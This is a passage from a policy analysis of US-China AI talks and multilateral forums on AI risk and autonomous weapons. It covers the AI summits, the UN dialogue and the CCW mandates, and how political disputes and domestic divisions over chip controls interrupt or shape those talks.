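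On limits to AI itself, the two countries are still partway through the first of Tomlin's steps. Both say publicly that the technology poses dangers they should discuss, but neither has offered the other a limit on training, release or computing power. Agreeing to hold a dialogue does not move them further along Tomlin's scale, and neither does the understanding on military decisions as Bessent describes it.

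The incident channel has got further. In September both governments stated the same commitment in nearly the same words, which is enough for the fourth step, mutual agreement, on that one subject. The fifth step is unfinished. If UDN is right that officials have been discussing an agenda and participants, they are working on that step for the wider dialogue, but nobody has published a timetable or named a team for settling the channel's terms.

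Observers disagree about how much more to expect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In his commentary for Caixin, Gilad Abiri wants the two governments to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has promised an exchange of best practices on the same subject, which would not commit either government to anything. A proposal that both countries require the same test before release would be the first offer to negotiate on frontier AI risk as a whole.

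One missed month is not enough to say the talks have lapsed, especially with the presidents due to meet again soon. But in August 2024 the two governments also expected another round "at an appropriate time" and never set a date. A date announced in Miami would be better evidence that the dialogue is continuing than another statement about human control.

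## Multilateral talks on AI risk

Two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, diplomats from 128 countries finished a week of talks in Geneva about weapons that select their own targets. They spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words, according to the Reuters report *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). In one of these disputes, Boursorama's *Accord à la conférence de l'ONU vers un possible encadrement international* reports, some governments would not agree to "negotiate" rules for these weapons but accepted "elaborate".

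Two governments can start negotiating as soon as both want to, but a forum of many states first needs its members' authorization. None of the forums that discuss AI has clearly obtained it.

### How a forum moves from discussion to negotiation

Diplomats call that decision a *mandate*, and its wording determines what the participants may do. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In their first mandate on autonomous weapons, its members asked the chair to convene experts "to discuss" the questions these weapons raise, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. If the chair of such a meeting starts drafting treaty clauses, any delegate can object that the mandate covers only discussion. A mandate to negotiate, by contrast, completes the fourth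 of Tomlin's steps, mutual agreement, for all the members at once.

The members also need a rule for making decisions. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects, even if some members dislike it. Passing a proposal becomes harder as membership grows. If each of 128 states had a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass about 28 percent of the time. At 3 percent, it would pass only about 2 percent of the time. Under a two-thirds rule, it would almost certainly pass in either case. Real objections aren't independent, because allies tend to object together, but the calculation shows how little opposition is needed to block a proposal under consensus.

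The agenda and the rules of procedure usually require consensus as well. A state can therefore hold up a meeting before discussion of the subject begins, without having to defend an unpopular position on it.

Supporters of a blocked proposal can take it to a body that decides by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. But the vote could not make any state join the treaty, and Russia never has.

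Negotiators then need a draft text and a deadline. The chair often writes a "rolling text" and revises it after each session, so that disagreements narrow to particular phrases. The deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. The CCW's members, for example, hold a review conference every five years, but the conference can give their experts more time if they have not produced a treaty.

### The AI summits

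The international AI summits have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The host government drafts a declaration, and each government decides whether to sign it. One country's refusal cannot stop the others from signing, but a signature creates no legal obligation.

Britain convened the first summit on frontier AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, study them scientifically and keep meeting, but did not promise to restrain any model or company. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments and AI companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models.

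The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to discussing limits. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and they intended to have proposals ready for the next summit. Their examples of such risks included help with chemical or biological weapons and an ability to evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement, and its reasons are unclear. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Ten countries and the EU also signed a leaders' declaration that named innovation and inclusiveness as goals alongside safety.

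Governments did not agree on any thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and broadened it to include jobs, energy use and access to AI for poorer countries. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final statement, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain wanted more practical detail on global governance and thought the text did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice-President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity and that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

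India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Close to 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Most of it is about spreading the benefits of AI through wider access to computing power, training and scientific cooperation. It also calls for secure and trustworthy AI, but leaves governments to pursue this voluntarily. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said during the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States could still sign because the declaration did not propose any.

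The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the texts became less specific about severe harm. One reason is that more countries took part, most of which do not build frontier models and have good reason to care more about access to AI than about a laboratory losing control of it. But wider participation alone doesn't explain why work on the Seoul thresholds faded, since the countries that had promised it could have continued as a smaller group. The change of government in Washington probably mattered more. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

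### The network of AI safety institutes

The Seoul summit led to more durable cooperation among technical staff. Ten countries and the EU agreed there that their AI safety institutes would work together, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

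The members have tested models together, beginning with a trial on one from the American company Meta. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, they can find out whether the cause is the translation of a question, the settings or the scoring. This work is slow, but governments would need it before they could agree on a limit defined by a test, since a company could otherwise pass in one country and fail in another.

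In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name accurately describes what the members do, and it made participation easier to defend in Washington.

China was not a founding member of the network and has not joined. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a coalition rather than a single government institute. China's absence limits what the network can do about frontier AI, because the United States and China build most of the leading models and are not comparing their tests there. Chinese membership could also be difficult for the United States, which uses CAISI to look for security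 flaws in Chinese models.

### The United Nations, China's new organisation and the American refusal

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel with Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's purpose as discussing international cooperation, sharing best practices, and helping AI contribute to development.

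The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. UN Secretary-General Guterres said there that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially children's safety, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

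But its members gave the Dialogue no mandate to negotiate an agreement, and they had no draft to amend and no deadline. Its main product is a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which other governments did not have to approve. In it, the co-chairs report four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the first two as the promise of AI for development, weighed against its risks, and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills.

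Frontier risk is only part of this agenda, and governments seem to want it that way. Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, still hoped that the session would bring AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that negotiated the UN's founding charter. The next session is due in New York in 2027, but the Dialogue's purpose does not require governments to begin negotiating there either.

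China has gone further in building an institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The agreement is a real commitment between states to create an organisation, but it does not commit China to limit its own frontier models. Without the United States, the organisation also cannot do much about American models. China and its partners could use it to agree on standards, but Washington would then probably see it as a rival bloc and be less willing to adopt them.

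The United States is unlikely to join any of these projects soon, judging by Trump's remarks at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling the technology "almost completely good", though he also said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful". He apparently objects more to other countries having a say over American companies than to precautions, since he had accepted a warning line with China two months earlier. In a forum that works by consensus, an American objection is enough to block a negotiating mandate. In the General Assembly, other members could outvote the United States, but they would then be writing rules for an industry whose leading companies are mostly American.

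### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons are much older than any of these forums. Once activated by a person, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Not all of them use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, and few need anything like a frontier model. But the talks involve many of the same governments, which have been arguing about human control of machines for more than a decade.

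After informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the CCW's members set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2018 the group considered whether to recommend formal negotiations. Mary Wareham, a campaigner for a ban, named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. The states had not yet agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The next year, a draft proposed two more years of talks towards "a framework", and Human Rights Watch (2019) responded that the talks had been at this point before.

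The 2021 review conference could have ordered negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this, against the wishes of most countries there. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. The members instead gave the experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals.

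States gave the expert group on autonomous weapons a stronger mandate in November 2023. The experts were to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. This allowed them to draft text, but the mandate did not prejudge the kind of instrument, and states had not agreed that it would be a treaty. The group had three years for the first time, though *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a page on the Dutch government site Netherlands and You, says it was instructed to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

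Meanwhile, disputes over procedure took up the members' annual meetings. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the delegates met informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

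The experts made more progress. At their session in March 2026, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the chair's rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week, by the count of the peace organisation WILPF. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but only after concessions. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a human to check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

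In his account of Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions. About eleven weeks before he said this, American diplomats had helped delete a fairly precise version of the same idea. The administration may support human involvement in principle and still refuse to have it defined in a multilateral text.

On 29 October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, according to Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*.

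The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda because it wanted to confine statements by the European Union and other observers to one session at the end of the week, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. The chair suspended the opening session soon after it began, and much of the week's work took place informally.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that their proposal failed, although around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States suggested discussing voluntary guidelines for five years, according to Clubic. Before dawn on 21 November, the members agreed on a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The experts will "elaborate" an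 instrument by consensus and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding.

Russia's obstruction was the most visible. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a statement everyone could accept. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of that report, adds that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, while China was open to a new protocol. Under consensus, a reluctant government can stay quiet while another objects, so it is hard to know how many would have blocked a binding mandate if Russia had not.

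The new mandate is hard to place on Tomlin's scale. The members have settled much of the fifth step, including who will meet, for how long and under what rule. But they have completed only part of the fourth, because they agreed to write a text without agreeing that it should commit them to anything. This reverses Tomlin's order, as the American freeze proposal of 1964 did.

### Summits on military AI

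Other military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence or planning operations, have had their own summits since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, known as Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Like the AI summits, it produces texts that governments can endorse or ignore.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
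| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Russia endorsed none of the three texts. The Hague text was a modest call for responsible use. In Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed more detailed principles, including human control over nuclear weapons. China declined that provision two months before Xi accepted similar wording in Lima. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries represented endorsed the text. The two leading AI powers, first China and then the United States, stopped endorsing the texts as they moved from general principles towards practice.

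In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, with the United States and Russia against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It also demanded human control over nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France against. The United States had already affirmed that principle with China, so its vote is another sign that a government may reject an idea from an assembly even after accepting it from a rival.

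### How far each forum has got

In the table, a forum counts as having reached a step if a substantial group of its members has reached it. The last column shows the kind of stall.

| Forum | Furthest point on the five steps | Form of stall |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Searching for options, when ministers in Seoul planned to set thresholds | Repetition: later summits did not take the thresholds forward |
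| Network of AI safety institutes | Helps governments identify the problem | None: its members did not set out to negotiate |
| UN Global Dialogue | Partway through identifying the problem | None yet, after one session |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Partway through identifying the problem, as regards limits on frontier AI | None yet: it is still new |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | One side's commitment to negotiate, with mutual agreement only partly complete | Repetition, with brief suspensions over procedure |
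| REAIM summits | Partway through identifying the problem | Repetition, with fewer major powers endorsing each text |

When multilateral talks on AI risk stall, the participants usually keep meeting and repeat the same discussions, because a forum with a secretariat, a budget and a calendar rarely lapses. Its members would have to agree to stop.

### Whether slow forums help

Supporters of broad forums can point to the growing number of countries that want to regulate autonomous weapons. In 2018 campaigners counted 26 countries in favour of a total ban. By 2021, 40 wanted new international law, and in 2026 about 100 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) supported binding rules. These figures measure slightly different positions, but the trend is clear. Small foreign ministries also learned enough from years of meetings to take a position.

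There is also an argument for consensus. Before the 2021 conference, the French disarmament ambassador, Yann Hwang, said the CCW's strength was that it included the main military powers, so everyone would accept whatever limits it agreed. Radio-Canada's *À Genève, pas d’entente pour des négociations sur l’utilisation des robots tueurs* also reports the Swiss reply that some countries were misusing the rule to block everything. They can both be right, because consensus makes an agreement more valuable but much less likely. The CCW adopted its last new protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, in 2003.

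*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. Countries that buy AI from abroad have few other places to raise their fears about it with the United States and China.

Critics think the talks have become a substitute for action. After the 2023 mandate, Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the members had committed themselves to three years of low ambition, although Guterres and the Red Cross wanted a treaty by 2026. Opponents can also use one forum to keep a subject out of others. A UN record shows that in 2023 one delegation objected to a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the CCW's experts were the "only and best forum". This is close to what Iklé meant by talks held for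 delay, and armies went on developing the weapons in the meantime.

Still, the critics have to show that more would have happened without the forum. Russia and the United States would probably have refused a binding treaty anywhere. But the CCW may have delayed a treaty among willing countries, like those that banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports diplomats' objection that a ban does little if the countries making the weapons stay out. Campaigners answer that the landmine ban made the weapon disreputable even among countries that never joined. That effect has weakened, since five European countries near Russia decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty.

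The diplomats' objection to a treaty without the largest powers is stronger for frontier AI than it was for landmines. Dozens of countries used or stored landmines, so a ban without those powers still removed a great many mines. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would cover very few of the laboratories that build the most capable systems.

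## How outside disputes and domestic politics interrupt talks

A single government can halt two-way talks, whereas large forums rarely stop meeting. At a press conference on 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China had halted consultations with the US on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

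Linkage makes one set of talks depend on conduct in another dispute. Both powers use it. President Johnson postponed strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union after it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and in February 2023 the US secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon flew over the United States.

### Why a government halts talks over something else

China could not cancel an American arms sale, but it could halt a dialogue in response. This was a middle course between a protest, which the US government is used to, and harsher measures. Trade penalties would also have hurt Chinese companies, and a show of force near Taiwan could have led to a clash. Halting a dialogue draws immediate attention without costing exporters money, and the government can reverse it later.

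Halting talks also does more harm to the side that wants them more. American officials have usually been keener than Chinese ones to discuss nuclear weapons and military crises, so Beijing could stop those talks in protest and lose relatively little.

New dialogues are especially easy to halt. After one or two meetings there is no agreement to break, few staff have work that depends on the talks, and any results are uncertain and years away. In the invented figures used earlier, Government B attended talks mainly for their side effects and gained a net 7, so it would walk out if it thought the protest was worth 8. By contrast, a government that cancelled the tariff arrangement of September 2026 would quickly face complaints from its importers.

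Restarting talks is harder, because the act that caused the offence has usually not been reversed. An official who proposed a new date would seem to accept that act. Lin said China would keep communicating on arms control if the United States respected its "core interests" and created the "necessary conditions". These terms are so vague that only a political leader can decide whether the United States has met them. This is one reason summits matter so much for suspended talks. Two presidents can restore a channel as part of a general improvement in relations, without either giving way on the original dispute.

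### The cyber working group, 2013 to 2015

Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a cybersecurity working group when they met at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013. The Americans had planned to confront China about the theft of company secrets. But according to Brookings' *A new type of cyber relations?*, The Guardian published its first story on American surveillance based on Edward Snowden's leaks two days before the summit, which put Obama on the defensive.

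On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into six American organisations. According to Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, the officers had allegedly stolen information useful to Chinese state companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. China denied the allegations and suspended the two countries' cyber working group the same day. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), attributed the suspension to Washington's "lack of sincerity" about solving cyber problems through dialogue.

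This is only partly a case of linkage, since the charges concerned the subject the group was set up to discuss. Segal thought the suspension was bad for both countries, because they shared an interest in preventing third parties from attacking critical infrastructure and needed a bilateral channel to make progress.

The talks restarted under pressure. In the weeks before Xi's state visit in September 2015, American newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions over cyber theft. According to PBS, China then sent a delegation under Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official in charge of law enforcement, to work out a deal. On 25 September the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal business secrets for its own companies.

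The arrangements for the new talks were much more detailed than those for AI eleven years later. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) names the ministries that would take part and says a minister would be in charge on each side. The dialogue would meet twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, and would have a hotline for problems with requests for help. The first meeting took place on schedule that December. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* reports that officials settled how to ask each other for help with cybercrime and agreed to define procedures for the hotline.

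It was less clear whether the agreement reduced hacking. Security companies reported new attacks on American pharmaceutical firms three weeks later, and Segal wondered whether China had mainly wanted to avoid sanctions and protect an important summit. Even if that was its motive, China had gone from suspending a working group to accepting a ministerial dialogue in sixteen months.

### The channels cut in August 2022

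Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China regards the island as part of its territory and had told the United States to stop the visit. President Biden had said publicly that the US military thought the trip was a bad idea. He could not forbid it because Congress is a separate branch of government, but China still held his administration responsible.

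On 5 August 2022, China's Foreign Ministry announced eight measures, saying that Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan despite China's strong opposition. It cancelled talks between regional military commanders and between defence policy officials, as well as meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for preventing accidents between Chinese and US ships and aircraft. It also suspended climate talks, along with cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

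Climate change and drug trafficking are unrelated to Taiwan, and although the military channels are related to it, that is a reason to keep them open, since commanders would most need to reach each other during a crisis over Taiwan.

Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. The military talks and cooperation against illegal drugs did not resume until the two presidents met at Woodside a year later.

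### The nuclear arms control talks, 2023 to 2024

American and Chinese officials held one round of consultations on nuclear arms control, on 6 November 2023. Over the following months Washington approved several arms packages for Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists military electronics and support worth $300 million in December and $75 million in February, followed in June by aircraft parts worth $300 million and drones and similar weapons worth $360 million. In April Biden also signed a law that included $2 billion to help Taiwan and others in the region buy arms.

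China did not suspend the talks after either of the winter packages. The sales may have added up until Beijing felt it had to respond, or Beijing may have had little interest in another round and used the sales as a reason to refuse one. The second explanation is plausible because eight months had passed without a second meeting, so the talks may have been lapsing before China suspended them. In response to the suspension, the State Department said that tying the talks to Taiwan undermined strategic stability and raised the risk of an arms race.

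China did not suspend the AI talks, which had begun only two months earlier, and in August it agreed in principle to another round. Four months after the suspension, Xi accepted the sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, so Beijing had closed one forum without refusing all discussion of nuclear weapons. China may have spared the AI talks because no round was scheduled for it to cancel, or because Washington would have minded losing them less.

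### A channel that was meeting in 2026

People often hope an AI dialogue will become a channel like the military maritime consultations, where officers review how ships and aircraft have behaved in encounters and discuss how to avoid collisions. In 2026 the officers met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times (2026). The Shanghai meeting went ahead even though Washington had announced new restrictions on chips two days before it opened.

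Practical work does not protect a channel from political disputes. The US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement talks were interrupted twice, though their work was just as useful in those years. In December 2020, Chinese officers failed to join a scheduled video session after an argument about the agenda. In August 2022, China cancelled the talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and its officers did not meet the Americans through this channel again until April 2024, in Honolulu.

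| Channel | Level | Use to each side | Reason China gave for halting it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber working group | Officials | Washington wanted less theft; both wanted to avoid attacks on infrastructure | Criminal charges against five officers, May 2014 | A ministerial dialogue, agreed 16 months later after a threat of American sanctions |
| Climate and law enforcement channels | Envoys and police | Both benefited, but Washington especially wanted help with drugs | Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Presidents' meetings in November 2022 and November 2023 |
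| Nuclear arms control consultations | Senior officials | Washington wanted to know more about a growing arsenal; China had less to gain | Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | A broad declaration on strategic stability by the Chinese, Russian and American leaders, November 2026 |
| Military maritime consultations | Military officers | Both wanted to avoid collisions | Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Meetings from April 2024, still continuing in November 2026 |

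The clearest pattern is that suspended channels reopened around meetings between presidents. Neither the participants' rank nor the subject explains which talks stopped, since junior officers and climate envoys lost their channels on the same day. The usefulness of the talks explains a little more. The nuclear talks were probably the least useful to China and have been the slowest to recover, but the maritime consultations don't fit this explanation.

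The table has very few cases, and it includes them because the talks stopped. A fair test would also count disputes that didn't interrupt talks, such as the winter arms packages. Nobody can estimate from this record how likely the next dispute is to interrupt the AI dialogue. But the record shows that China has halted channels it needed itself, so one official's assurance that a channel is "purely technical" would give little reason to expect it to survive a dispute.

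### The negotiation at home

People who never attend a dialogue can also stop it. In Robert Putnam's two-level game, a country's legislature, agencies and industries can block what its leader agrees to abroad. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements a leader could get accepted at home. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

In a hypothetical example, US chip restrictions are scored from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). China would sign an agreement at 4 or below, and an American president would accept anything from 3 to 8, so the two leaders could settle on 3 or 4. But if Congress and the agencies that must carry out the agreement will not go below 6, the American win-set, or range of acceptable agreements, shrinks to between 6 and 8 and no longer overlaps with China's.

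A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that nobody at home would accept a larger concession. But it also makes the negotiator's promises less reliable. Putnam distinguished a government that breaks an agreement for its own gain from a leader who wants to keep an agreement but cannot get it approved at home. The other government may find it hard to tell which of these it is dealing with.

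Domestic politics becomes a bigger obstacle as talks advance. Trump could agree to exchange views with Xi without anyone else's approval. An incident line depends on companies reporting their accidents. A compulsory test before a model's release would probably need a law, and the companies would lobby over its details.

### Divisions in Washington

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on exporting certain chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would judge export licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. In November the department announced much tougher rules after a long fight inside the cabinet.

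*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), which draws on six senior sources, reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips in May, in August and on 5 November, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, held it up each time. On 5 November, Bessent, the secretary of state, the defence secretary and the trade representative all wanted to act, but Lutnick warned in the Oval Office that it would "start a trade war with China". Trump sided with the others, and Lutnick then offered to develop some options. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

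The new rule finally appeared on 16 November, amid a scandal over suspected Chinese spying connected with Nvidia. China denied the spying. Although his government had just announced the rule, Trump told reporters that morning that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). A week later, Trump helped Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls, get his job back.

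This quarrel could affect the AI dialogue because Bessent has promised to exchange ideas with China on testing advanced models, but the institute that tests them, CAISI, belongs to Lutnick's Commerce Department. If Commerce could delay an order the president had approved three times, it could presumably also delay giving Bessent the staff and data he needs.

However, the rule may have made talking easier for Bessent at home, because critics would find it harder to accuse him of going soft on China in the same week that he imposed chip restrictions on it. Daniel Remler, now at the Center for a New American Security, told the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) that Bessent was signalling that work with Beijing on AI risks would not come at the expense of measures such as limits on chip exports.

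Divisions within the American government may also have made China more patient. In 2014 the Foreign Ministry treated charges by American prosecutors as an act of "the US side". In November 2026 Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted (Hindustan Times, *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). If Beijing thinks the president is friendlier than his officials, it has a reason not to punish him for their actions.

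### Congress and industry

Congress cannot easily stop a dialogue that the president wants, but its actions can lead China to suspend one. Pelosi's trip led to one suspension, and the 2024 law on military aid contributed to another. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that the Democrats were signalling a push for strict controls on advanced chips. Lawmakers were also close to a deal to ban Chinese cars.

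They may also have to deal with the November rule. The Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed, would give the Commerce Department clear power to control the renting of computing capacity abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether the department has authority for the whole rule. If Congress put the rule into law, a president could no longer relax it alone in a bargain with Xi, which would shrink the American win-set.

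American chip companies would welcome some concessions that Congress would reject. Nvidia has argued that selling its less powerful chips to China keeps the country dependent on American technology and discourages it from developing its own. Caputo and Curi report that Huang had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick of this.

### What is known about China's side

China's legislature will not reject an agreement that Xi supports, but he still has to weigh competing interests, which outsiders learn about mostly from analysts. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the more influential part of the leadership wants China to make its own semiconductors and eventually stop using Nvidia's, despite the wish to keep up with American AI companies. American controls partly help that group by pushing Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Chan therefore doubted that China would react strongly to the new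 rule.

The Chinese Communist Party holds a major congress in 2027, at which observers expect Xi to secure a fourth term, and he is still purging senior officials. The Hindustan Times suggests this gives him a reason to keep relations with the United States steady. The same circumstances could also make him less willing to look weak if Washington did something the Chinese public could not ignore, especially over Taiwan.

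So far, China has threatened to retaliate and then held back. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington went on "its own way". A week later the ministry extended a pause in its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further. China is not linking the two for now, but it can return to doing so whenever it chooses.

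### The disputes that could interrupt the AI dialogue

The most immediate dispute is over the chip rule. Washington had already barred the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could use them by renting time in data centres elsewhere. Horsley (2026), in *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*, compares this to someone getting around a local gambling ban by using a website based where gambling is legal. Suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

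The US licence requirement for remote access to computing power could hurt Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027. But the effects will take time to appear. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which takes them to mid-February. Zhou said China's response would depend on the damage to its companies, so China may not respond until then.

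No public evidence connects the rule with the AI round that the two governments had planned for November. The Los Angeles Times expected Bessent and He to discuss AI in Shenzhen, but neither government has announced that they did. China has not said that it suspended any talks. A government that halts talks as a punishment has to say so, because the other side may not otherwise recognize it as one. The round may have been quietly delayed, or officials may have been too busy to hold it.

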